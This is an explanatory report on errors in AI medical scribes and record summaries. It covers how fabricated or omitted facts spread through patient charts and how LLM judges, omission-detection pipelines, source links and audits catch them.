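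The entry dated from around the time he had gone to the hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention that. It described him as having type 2 diabetes, along with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from coronary artery disease. It also listed medications and doses he had never taken. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". These placeholder names suggest that the model may have generated a sample document instead of summarizing the real one. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

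A person had reviewed the entry. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), said that a medical summarizer at the practice had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error and said that staff review every document before filing it.

If this account is correct, the case differs from the usual picture of automation bias, because the reviewer noticed the error but then saved the wrong version, which was still available to file. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true, since the reviewer's mistake would have been harmless if the AI's original summary had been right.

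The known consequences were a worrying letter and an unnecessary appointment, and Nolan reports no wrong treatment. But the false entry also included heart disease, which a doctor treating the man in an emergency might have taken seriously. The patient was young, healthy and able to request and understand his record. If he had been 80 with several real illnesses, he and the nurse might not have questioned another one.

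### From one note to the next summary

The London error went from a summary to a record and then, presumably, to a screening invitation. John Lee describes a longer chain, which he calls "laundered history", in *AI in Clinical Practice*, his slides for an April 2026 National Academies workshop. An error in a scribe's note enters the problem list, a running list of the patient's conditions, and from there reaches registries and hospital databases. The next AI summary presents it as confirmed history.

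Suppose that the invented woman is short of breath and her doctor says, "This could be heart failure, so let's get an ultrasound." This table follows the error if the scribe drops the doubt:

| Step | What it contains | Evidence for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | "Heart failure", which the doctor signs | Models drop such hedges in tests, and patients have found false diagnoses in their records |
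| Problem list | Heart failure, among her conditions | Similar to the London case, in which false diagnoses entered the patient's record |
| Referral | "Known heart failure", in a letter to a cardiologist | Inference |
| Billing code | The code for heart failure | Inference |
| Next AI summary | "History of heart failure", with a link to the signed note | Models repeat diagnoses from earlier notes in tests |

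Lee argues for this chain of steps, but nobody seems to have followed a single AI error through all of them. Some of the connections do exist, since Epic sells both a scribe and summaries of recent notes.

Old suspected diagnoses can carry over into new summaries. When Liu and colleagues planted unsupported diagnoses in hospital records, some appeared in the AI summaries, though the summaries almost always kept the hedged wording. In Golchini and colleagues' emergency department study, the AI summary of one patient included a blood clot in a vein that drains the brain. Doctors had suspected the clot at first, but the final MRI did not appear to show it. The physician's summary of the same patient contained the same mistake, so the problem isn't specific to AI. When Duke's researchers checked five of Scout's outputs by hand, one of the two main kinds of real error was outdated information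 that newer notes contradicted.

The referral and billing steps are more speculative. In both, a person normally has a chance to notice the error, and an AI scribe may even make billing more accurate on average. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that notes became more accurate for diagnosis billing in a randomized trial of 66 practitioners. That result is weak evidence about rare false diagnoses, because average accuracy can improve while one patient gets the wrong code.

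Repetition can make a false diagnosis look better supported than it is. A new doctor who sees heart failure in a note, a problem list, a referral letter and a bill may take them for four independent pieces of evidence, when all four come from one dropped word. Clicking the link in the AI summary wouldn't reveal the error, because the signed note also contains "heart failure".

The ultrasound might stop the error. If it shows a healthy heart, the cardiologist will probably write that she doesn't have heart failure. But someone still has to remove the diagnosis from the problem list and from anywhere else it was copied. An AI summary could help by showing that the cardiologist's letter and the problem list disagree, but this is far from reliable. The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study found 62.1% of the summaries effective at bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent information.

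An omission spreads differently. If the woman also mentions black stools and the scribe leaves them out, the problem list won't include bleeding, the referral will list only breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the next AI summary will accurately reflect an incomplete note. Nothing false has been copied, so nobody can find the error by searching the record. It is most likely to be corrected if she mentions the symptom again, but she may assume that the next doctor already knows.

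A doctor's reasoning can disappear in the same way. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, showed examples of her notes at the workshop where Lee spoke. In a plan she wrote herself for a lupus patient, she explained why she wanted to reduce the steroid dose and what she would suspect if the patient's facial swelling came back. A typical plan from the scribe was mostly a list of drugs and doses. A colleague reading a later summary of that plan could learn what she prescribed but not why, and might reverse a decision without knowing its purpose. Yazdany writes this part of the note herself because that is how she thinks the case through.

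Chart summaries may be less likely to start such a chain. The record software used in the UCLA trial doesn't store them in the chart, so an error in one reaches later records only if the clinician repeats it in a note or acts on it. But when a decision turns out badly, the chart won't show the summary the clinician read.

### Other reported errors

Yazdany also described an error in a treatment plan. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Yazdany doesn't say in her slides who caught the mistake or whether it affected the patient. If it had stayed in the note, another clinician could have renewed the drug, believing the patient's specialist wanted it continued.

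*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, August 2026) reports on a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and later found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter. Such a statement could affect how later clinicians treat her, for example if she needs strong painkillers. As with the NHS scribe errors that Stanciuc describes, the patient noticed the mistake.

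Patients seldom find out when a doctor hasn't seen information they gave. One patient quoted in Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) wrote that details they had entered in Anima's system for sorting patients' requests had several times not reached the family doctor they saw, and that things had been missed as a result. This is one patient's account, and the cause could have been the AI summary, another part of the software or a doctor who didn't read the whole request.

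Medical records also contained many errors before these tools became common. In a survey of 1,800 adults in England, 409 (23%) said they had found mistakes or missing details in their records, according to Campbell (2025). Some errors involved only a name or a date of birth, but others had led to missed tests, refused care or unnecessary medication, and some records listed illnesses the patients had never had. The survey wasn't specific to AI, and no comparable figure exists for records that AI tools helped to write. The reported incidents therefore show how AI errors can get into a record, but not whether records now contain more errors than before.

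## Automated checks for missing information

Clinicians miss many of the errors in AI drafts, and people who read the record later are even less able to catch them. A busy hospital can't have a second clinician check every AI note against its source. Developers have therefore turned to LLM judges, language models that compare a note or summary with its source and flag errors. These judges are fairly good at finding false statements but poor at detecting omissions, although newer methods have narrowed the gap.

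### Checking each claim against the chart

The usual way to check a summary is claim by claim. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a checker they built at Stanford that works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into short claims, such as "She takes apixaban."
2. The same model splits every note in the chart into facts and stores them in a searchable database.
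3. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
4. An LLM judge reads the claim beside those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

The summary's score is the share of its claims that the chart supports. For one AI summary about a man with an infected bile duct, the chart supported 27 of 30 claims, a score of 90%. One of the other three claims was that he was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nurses' notes, it was for a procedure.

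To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 sentences and claims from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays. On the AI-written accounts, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of short claims. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Fox and colleagues cite a newer result of 93.2% for a checker of this kind.

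VeriFact matched the majority vote of clinicians more often than clinicians matched each other, and Chung and colleagues suggest that it therefore checks facts better than the average clinician. This comparison favors the software because a majority vote removes individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably also match the vote more often than they match one colleague. The high agreement also comes mostly from claims that are plainly true. When at least one clinician thought the chart failed to support a claim in an AI summary, pairs of clinicians gave the claim the same label only about a third of the time.

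VeriFact also treats whatever is in the chart as true, so it would have found support for the London patient's false diabetes diagnosis.

Like the error counts for ChatEHR, the supported share does not measure omissions, and it can rise when a summary leaves more out. Suppose one summary of the invented woman with the painful knee contains ten claims, including one about her bleeding ulcer. If the chart supports nine of them, the summary scores 90%. Another summary contains only the sentence "She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day." That claim is true, so the summary scores 100%.

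Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address omissions. They also propose that software use the scores to decide whether to reject and rewrite a draft before a clinician sees it. A system that used only the supported share would keep the one-sentence summary and reject the one that mentions the ulcer.

### A test with facts removed on purpose

Research outside medicine had already given reasons to doubt that asking the judge whether anything is missing would reliably reveal omissions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave models an original document and an edited copy. As Fox and colleagues describe the results, models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deletions.

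Fu and colleagues attribute these failures to the attention mechanism, which a model uses to relate pieces of text to each other. Where text is missing, the mechanism has nothing to attach to. Models did much better when the researchers put a marker at each gap, but a hospital can't do that without already knowing where the gaps are.

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a benchmark that tests how well LLM judges detect omissions from clinical notes. The test requires notes in which a specific fact is known to be missing. To produce them, the researchers first had a model list the facts in each consultation transcript, then used three further model checks to correct the list. They next corrected a clinician's note so that it contained the listed facts. Finally, they made a copy of the corrected note with one fact removed.

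Removing a fact completely was hard because the notes stated 32% of the facts in more than one place. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The final evaluation used 495 pairs of notes. In 293 pairs, the flawed note had an omission. The edit removed the fact entirely in 150 of these, left a fragment of it in 86, and left a full restatement elsewhere in the note in 57. In the other 202 pairs, the flawed note had an added or altered statement.

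The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, all running on the same GPT model, by varying three things. They told the judge to check only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. They asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. They used a single answer or combined eight.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the matching note without the flaw, counting each tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. One judge design scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and scored both notes the same in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

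The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The omission scores overstate how well the designs would work in a hospital, because they come from comparing two versions of a note, one of them intact, and a hospital has only one version. When given single notes, the design that scored highest in the paired comparison flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact ones. Another design flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the intact ones.

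### Rewording the question and voting

Changing how the researchers asked the question made little difference. Paired discrimination on omissions rose by an average of 0.052 when they told the judge to check for completeness, 0.053 when they asked for a score instead of a verdict, and 0.036 when they combined eight answers. The completeness instruction made the judge flag more notes of both kinds, while asking for a score made it flag fewer of both.

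The most useful change was to the prompt of a judge that Composo, the researchers' company, already used in its own work. The original prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help, but also adding a request to report significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the deletion alone. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, or about one sound note in eight. Software that automatically rewrote the prompts found versions that did better on the notes used in its search, but the improvement disappeared on other notes.

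Fox and colleagues explain these results much as Fu and colleagues do. A judge can check a suspect dose against the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence in the note to check. Physicians don't seem to have this imbalance. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients, they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

The results depend partly on the model and its settings. To keep costs realistic, the researchers did not let the eight designs reason before answering. When one design was allowed to reason, it improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of the pairs. A Gemini model caught about 20% of the notes that had omissions, with at most 3.6% false alarms, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better still. But the gap between the two kinds of error remained for Gemini and grew when the GPT model was allowed to reason more.

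### Listing the facts before checking the note

Changing the task helped much more. The software lists what should be in the summary and looks for each item, instead of asking whether anything is missing. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) had used this idea in *MED-OMIT* to measure omissions in AI notes. They had GPT-4 list the facts in a patient-clinician conversation, find the ones missing from the summary, and weight each by its effect on a list of possible diagnoses.

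A missing fact counts as 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. It can count for more if it is one of the few pieces of evidence for or against a diagnosis. The summary's score is the sum of these weights. In one example, a 49-year-old woman was tired and dizzy, and the summary left out her low hemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three minor facts (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8. One of the minor facts was a trip to the mountains of Vermont, which could have been critical if her doctor had suspected Lyme disease.

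Three doctors agreed with MED-OMIT on whether a fact was missing for 80.0% of 330 facts, and on its importance for 89.3%. Automation bias could have raised the second figure, because Schumacher and colleagues had filled in GPT-4's answer about importance and asked the doctors to change it if they disagreed.

Fox and colleagues turned the idea into a check that decides whether to flag a note. Their first version is a pipeline of separate steps:

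1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge answers a narrow question about each fact: does the note record it fully, partly or not at all? The software then takes a second look at any fact that seems to be absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

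For the woman with the painful knee, the list would include "had a bleeding stomach ulcer while taking ibuprofen", graded critical. If the scribe had left this out, the flag would show the ulcer with a quote from the part of the conversation where she mentioned it, so her doctor could check it in seconds.

The software could flag notes that cover a low share of the facts, instead of flagging any note that lacks a critical fact. But one missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points, and sound notes also leave out some facts, so low coverage is hard to tell from normal variation. In one comparison, flagging low coverage caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same answers from the judge and the same false-alarm rate.

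The second version uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts in the transcript, check the note for each and give a score out of 10. An automatic search had produced this prompt, and it worked well only once the researchers let the model reason. They ran it three times per note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10.

| Method | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
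|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt catches more omissions and costs about $0.05 per call, while the pipeline costs $0.45 per note. But the single prompt returns only a number, so the clinician has to reread the whole note to find out what is wrong. The pipeline is poor at spotting false statements, because a fabrication doesn't reduce the number of real facts in the note. A hospital that used it would also need to check the note claim by claim.

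Both versions fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears somewhere else in the note. Suppose the ulcer is missing from the woman's medical history, but the plan says to avoid ibuprofen because of it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes like this. The single prompt flagged 4, about as often as it flagged sound notes. These omissions are arguably the least harmful, since someone who reads the whole note will find the fact. But the other mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor who looks only at the medical history would miss it.

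The pipeline's results call for some caution because Composo, which designed it, sells evaluation tools. The pipeline also lists facts from the transcript much as the researchers did when they built the test, which could give it an advantage. A simpler fact-listing method with different prompts separated the pairs about as well, so that advantage probably doesn't fully explain the results. In a blind review of ten disagreements between the pipeline and the best ordinary judge, a physician sided with the pipeline every time, but the physician is one of the paper's authors.

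### What happens with 1,000 notes

Fox and colleagues audited three scribes and found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. At that rate, 154 of 1,000 notes would have an omission and 846 would not. The single prompt would find about 57 of the 154 (36.9%) and wrongly flag about 52 of the 846 (6.2%).

Only about half of the 109 flags would therefore be right. Of the 891 notes without a flag, 97 (10.9%) would still have an omission, compared with 15.4% of notes before the check. A clinician who assumed an unflagged note was complete would be wrong about one time in nine. The British mammogram readers who missed more cancers when the AI didn't mark them may have made a similar mistake.

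The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The audit found every omission that matters. It probably missed some, so the real number is likely to be higher than 154.
- Omissions in ordinary notes are as easy to detect as the ones the researchers created, with the same mix of serious and minor facts.
- The 846 other notes are as complete as the repaired notes in the benchmark.

The last two assumptions don't hold. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the scribe audit, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the audit had found no errors. Detection rates rose to 51.7% for the pipeline and 85.1% for the single prompt, but false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. This table applies each pair of rates to the same 1,000 notes:

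| Method | Notes used to measure its rates | Omissions found (of 154) | Other notes flagged (of 846) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 38 | 23 |
| Single prompt, flag below 10 | Benchmark | 57 | 52 |
| Pipeline | Scribe audit | 80 | 190 |
| Single prompt, flag below 10 | Scribe audit | 131 | 374 |
| Single prompt, flag below 8 | Scribe audit | 50 | 44 |

The thresholds failed because scribes' notes are less complete than the repaired ones. The pipeline flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each scribe note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. The single prompt gave a perfect 10 to at least 90% of the benchmark's sound notes, but to only 56% of the scribe notes in which the audit found no errors. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed or accepted.

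Lowering the single prompt's threshold from 10 to 8 brought the results close to the original ones. But the researchers chose the new threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so it may do worse on other notes. The false-alarm rate at the original threshold also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own notes, and probably reset it whenever it changed scribes.

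When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, its flag identified the same missing fact as the audit in 34 of 45 cases, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

### Longer records and flags that clinicians can read

A consultation is short enough for software to list every fact in it, but the record of a hospital stay can run to hundreds of sentences. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that scores each source sentence for its importance and for how well the summary covers it. It shows the clinician the sentences that seem important but missing from the summary. It also flags statements in the summary that the source doesn't seem to support.

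CARE also includes a way to set thresholds. A hospital decides what share of omissions it will allow to go unflagged on average, such as 15%, and labels some of its own documents. A statistical procedure then picks thresholds that should keep the share below that limit with 95% confidence. The method needs at least 19 labeled documents, and the guarantee holds only if later documents resemble them.

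In tests on five kinds of document, CARE flagged 89% to 92% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labeled. For short clinic conversations, this meant showing the clinician 29% of the source sentences. For hospital discharge records, which averaged about 359 sentences, it meant showing 236, or about two-thirds, so a clinician would gain little from the summary.

Three clinicians also completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. With CARE, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software flagged rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician didn't act on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE, so the study doesn't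 show that CARE made the final summaries more complete.

### Learning importance from past summaries

OmitEHR, the software Lin and colleagues used to find omissions in hospital summaries, bases its measure of importance on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The researchers collected notes from 5,000 hospital stays, totaling 2.9 million sentences. They used GPT-5-mini to label each sentence by whether the clinician's summary stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a much smaller model to predict from the notes alone which sentences a clinician would use.

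To check a new AI summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A language model compares each of these with the summary, and the software shows the clinician any the summary doesn't cover. A check takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence. The language model also does roughly the same amount of work as records get longer. That would matter for a chart of 359 notes, but the researchers tested only single hospital stays.

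The two physicians who reviewed OmitEHR's suggestions for 25 summaries also reviewed ten per summary from a version in which GPT-5-mini judged importance:

| Suggested omissions confirmed | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one physician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| By both physicians | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |

This is good evidence that past summaries contain useful information about importance. But the review doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, since nobody searched the full records for them. OmitEHR checks only the 100 sentences it keeps, which contained about half of those the clinicians had drawn on. In a direct comparison of the rankings, OmitEHR did slightly better than GPT-5-mini when GPT-5-mini's own labels served as the answer key. But on 300 sentences that clinicians had labeled, the difference could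 have been due to chance.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries also have gaps. Clinicians often leave out their reasoning and the patient's circumstances. If a hospital's doctors seldom mentioned old ulcers when they summarized a stay for pneumonia, OmitEHR would learn to rank such ulcers low and would not warn anyone when an AI summary omitted them. The same could happen with symptoms that doctors tend to take less seriously in some groups of patients. The check would then miss the omissions that clinicians make most often. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

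Retraining OmitEHR on a hospital's recent summaries could make the problem worse. They would include summaries that a language model had drafted and a clinician had barely changed, so OmitEHR would learn partly from the omissions it was supposed to catch.

### Who decides which facts matter

Each of these methods needs a person or model to decide what belongs in a summary, and graders often disagree. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same 171 details without written criteria. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

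The researchers then wrote a rubric. A detail is critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change what the next clinician does, or would remove a safety net or create a hidden risk. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. Two models using the rubric agreed with a kappa of 0.662, but they were a different pair from before and graded a larger set of details.

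A rubric makes grades more consistent, but it also affects their severity. One model graded 51% of a set of details as critical without the rubric and 64% with it. The physician author reviewed ten missing facts that the pipeline had flagged as critical and considered all ten clinically important, but agreed that they were critical in only one case at first and in six after reconsidering.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. The two physicians who reviewed OmitEHR's suggestions had a kappa of 0.43 on whether each suggestion was a meaningful omission. CARE left 6.7% of the omissions from clinic notes unflagged when measured against one clinician's labels and 21.0% when measured against another's, which is above the 15% limit.

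Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because importance depends on what the reader has to decide. MED-OMIT weights facts by their effect on the diagnosis, so it could undervalue a fact that matters only for treatment. OmitEHR follows what doctors at one hospital used to write. The rubric is based on the next clinician's actions, and it lists living alone as an example of a supporting fact when no immediate action depends on it. The pipeline would therefore usually not flag a note that omitted this fact, although living alone could matter a great deal for a patient who needs help getting to blood tests.

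A hospital could also set the pipeline to flag missing supporting facts. In the benchmark, this raised detection from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the pipeline then flagged 35.7% of the sound notes, because they often leave such facts out.

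## Source links, audits and the time that human checking takes

When software flags a possible omission, someone still has to compare the note or summary with its source. Someone also has to look for errors the software missed. Source links make single statements quicker to check, and audits can measure how many errors reach patients' records, but both take clinician time that the AI tools are meant to save.

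### From a list of references to a single sentence

Some source links bring the reader closer to the evidence than others. Verma and colleagues listed the source notes, with their types and dates, at the bottom of each heart failure summary. To check a statement, a physician had to scroll down to the list, open the right note and search it. The physicians valued these references but suggested making them appear when they hovered over the text, and showing who wrote the original entry to help them judge its accuracy. Duke's Scout instead links each claim to a passage.

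In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested links from summary sentences to single sentences in the source note. Their software splits the note into sentences and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then scores how similar each sentence is to the summary sentence. When the reader clicks on the summary sentence, the note opens beside it at the best match, which is highlighted. The software counts a match as verified if it scores at least 0.70, a threshold the developers chose by reviewing examples and did not validate statistically.

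A sentence in a summary can closely resemble the one in the source note and still contradict it. If the apixaban dose is 5 mg twice a day in the note but 2.5 mg twice a day in the summary, the sentences differ by only one number, so the software would probably class the wrong dose as verified. A doctor who clicked through to the note would see the correct dose, but one who relied on the classification alone would be falsely reassured.

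Forty-six medical students, residents and senior physicians tried the interface in 30-minute video calls between November 2023 and January 2024. They reviewed summaries of two invented charts, one about an ankle injury and one covering years of outpatient care. They thought aloud and clicked on as many sentences as they liked. On a standard usability survey, they gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and six answered 6 or lower.

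Clinicians in the study liked the links, but the study does not show that the links helped them find errors. Parambath and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately participants verified statements, and they had no comparison group that used a different kind of link. All three authors hold equity in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface.

There seems to be no published count of how often clinicians open source links in ordinary use. The closest figure comes from the heart failure study, where physicians who had a summary turned to the chart for only about three in ten questions. They were in an experiment with no patients waiting, so clinicians in a busy clinic may check less.

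### Showing what the summary left out

Links can't lead to facts that the summary omits, and more precise links could make omissions slightly harder to notice, though nobody seems to have tested this. A doctor who scrolls through an old discharge summary to find a dose may come across the bleeding ulcer on the way, but one who jumps straight to the highlighted line will see only the text around it.

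Other designs could at least show the reader where to look. With the 8,192-token limit of the tool that Kahl and colleagues tested, software that took the newest notes first would have used four of the 359 notes in the invented woman's chart. It could tell her doctor so in several ways:

- A date range: "Based on 4 of 359 notes, from the past 14 months."
- A list of unused notes, with the most important types first: "Not used: discharge summary, 24 months ago."
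- A flagged conflict: "Ibuprofen is on the medication list, but a hospital note advises against it."

The date range and the list would be easy to add, because the software already has a record of which notes it used. But a list of 355 unused notes would be useless unless the software sorted it well. The conflict warning works only if the software has processed both notes, so it would fail here, where the hospital note didn't fit in the input. None of these displays helps when the model processes a note but leaves out the important fact. To catch that kind of omission, the software has to show the reader the source sentences that the summary probably missed, as Bedi and colleagues' CARE does.

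### Minutes saved and minutes needed

In Duke's trial, Scout saved 3.64 minutes per case. In that time a doctor can read about 910 words, or 1.6% of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin. Reading the whole chart would take 235 minutes. If a summary makes 30 claims and each source link takes ten seconds to check, checking them all takes five minutes, which is also longer than the time Scout saved.

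Checking an ambient scribe's note against the full transcript or recording also takes longer than the scribe saves. The more effective scribe in the UCLA trial saved roughly 78 seconds in each visit where physicians used it, enough to read 325 words at 250 words a minute. At that speed, the transcript of a 2,000-word consultation takes eight minutes to read, and the recording takes as long to play as the visit.

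Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, found that a good draft may save no time when doctors check it fully. Three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. Each section appeared next to charts of the data behind it. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no serious safety problems. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand, and the difference from 5 could be due to chance.

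Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, in which the physicians felt they had to verify all of the draft, however accurate it was, because they were responsible for it. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers asked for ratings but did not time the reviews, and the three physicians' average ratings differed (4.00, 5.00 and 5.38).

Correcting errors in AI summaries adds to clinicians' work. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports that clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and that the summary was not thorough in 45%. The pilot did not clearly show that the tool reduced mental effort.

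### When partial checking makes sense

Clinicians can't check everything, so they have to choose. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the statement is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error, *H* is the harm it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Harm and cost need the same unit, such as minutes of a doctor's time.

Suppose one dose in 200 is wrong in an AI summary, and a ten-second click on the source link always reveals the error. Doctors would spend an average of 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, clicking for each error they found, so checking is worthwhile if preventing the error is worth more than that much of their time. That easily justifies checking the dose of a blood thinner, but not a detail about bunions.

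Omissions are harder to check for because the doctor doesn't know where to look. Reading the whole Wisconsin chart would take as long as seeing about 12 emergency patients at 20 minutes each, so it would take time away from other patients. A search tied to a decision takes far less time. Before prescribing an anti-inflammatory for the woman's knee, her doctor could search the chart for "ulcer" and "bleed", which might take a minute. If one in 100 such searches found something that mattered, the searches would be worthwhile as long as preventing the harm was worth more than 100 minutes of the doctor's time.

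This kind of partial checking is rational because the doctor chooses what to check based on how much harm an error could do. Participants in the click-to-inspect study said they wanted to verify important or unexpected statements. Looking for unexpected statements, however, will miss plausible errors, such as an incorrect dose that is also a common one.

### Audits need something to compare with

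An audit can measure how often errors get past the clinician who signs the note, though it can't protect every patient. Reviewers choose signed notes at random and compare each one with the recording of the visit. If the hospital has also kept the AI drafts, the reviewers can see what share of the drafts' errors clinicians corrected.

There is little time to check a signed note against the recording, because many organizations delete the recording soon after the clinician signs. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's account of an article by Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. This estimate comes from conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, because hospitals don't publish their policies. Institutions delete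 transcripts mainly because they fear lawyers could use them in malpractice suits. Many hospitals never receive the audio, while some AI companies keep de-identified recordings and transcripts to develop new products.

Published policies on how long to keep visit recordings vary widely. Dartmouth Health's *Will an AI Scribe Improve Your Doctor Visit?* presents deleting the recording shortly after the summary reaches the patient portal as a privacy measure. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a six-year retention period for audio, transcripts and notes. Jane's *AI Scribe* lets a clinic keep recordings indefinitely, delete them after a set number of days, or delete them as soon as the software produces a draft. With immediate deletion, even the clinician who signs the note can't check it against the recording.

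NHS England allows clinics to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. However, its suggested wording for telling patients about the scribe included a promise to delete the recording once the clinician had checked the notes. A clinic using this wording would have to change it before keeping recordings for an audit.

Keeping recordings creates privacy risks for patients and legal risks for hospitals. Recordings contain remarks about relatives, details that a clinician would leave out of a note, and the patient's own voice, so a breach would expose much more than a breach of the written record. Patients in England can ask for copies of any recordings a clinic keeps, and the clinic must then pause deletion. Some patients may refuse the scribe once they know how their data will be stored, as in the consent study that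 O'Kane and colleagues cite. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* reports Flynn's warning that keeping too much material creates its own risk in lawsuits.

Goodman and Morgan propose permanently removing identities from transcripts, and IPCSG adds that transcripts used only for quality improvement may have some protection from lawsuits. An audit could use de-identified transcripts only if the hospital also de-identified the matching notes. Reviewers who found a dangerous error would then be unable to correct that patient's record.

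A small random sample may be a better compromise. A health system with 100,000 recorded visits a year could select one in 200, ask those patients for permission, keep the 500 recordings for a month and then delete them. Clinicians shouldn't know which visits are in the sample, because they might check those notes more carefully. The health system should keep the audio as well as the transcript, because a reviewer can't tell from the transcript alone that the software misheard a drug name.

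The source of a chart summary stays in the chart, but the record software may not store the summary itself, in which case the hospital would have to start saving copies in order to audit them.

### How many clean notes are enough

To say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 1%, a hospital needs reviewers to check 299 random notes and find no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99<sup>299</sup>, which is just under 5%. For any other rate *p*, the number of notes *n* has to be large enough that (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is 5% or less.

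| Claim about notes with a serious error | Clean notes needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the rate gives roughly the number of notes needed. Bedi and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that CARE needs at least 19 labeled documents to set its thresholds for a 15% limit. One serious error in the sample raises the number of notes needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473.

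The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 299 clean notes show only that the rate is below about 2%. Reviewers also have to state what they count as an error, since the standard alone changed the result so much in Fox and colleagues' scribe audit. The result applies only to the kinds of notes in the sample, so a hospital that took all 299 from family doctors would learn little about its surgeons' notes.

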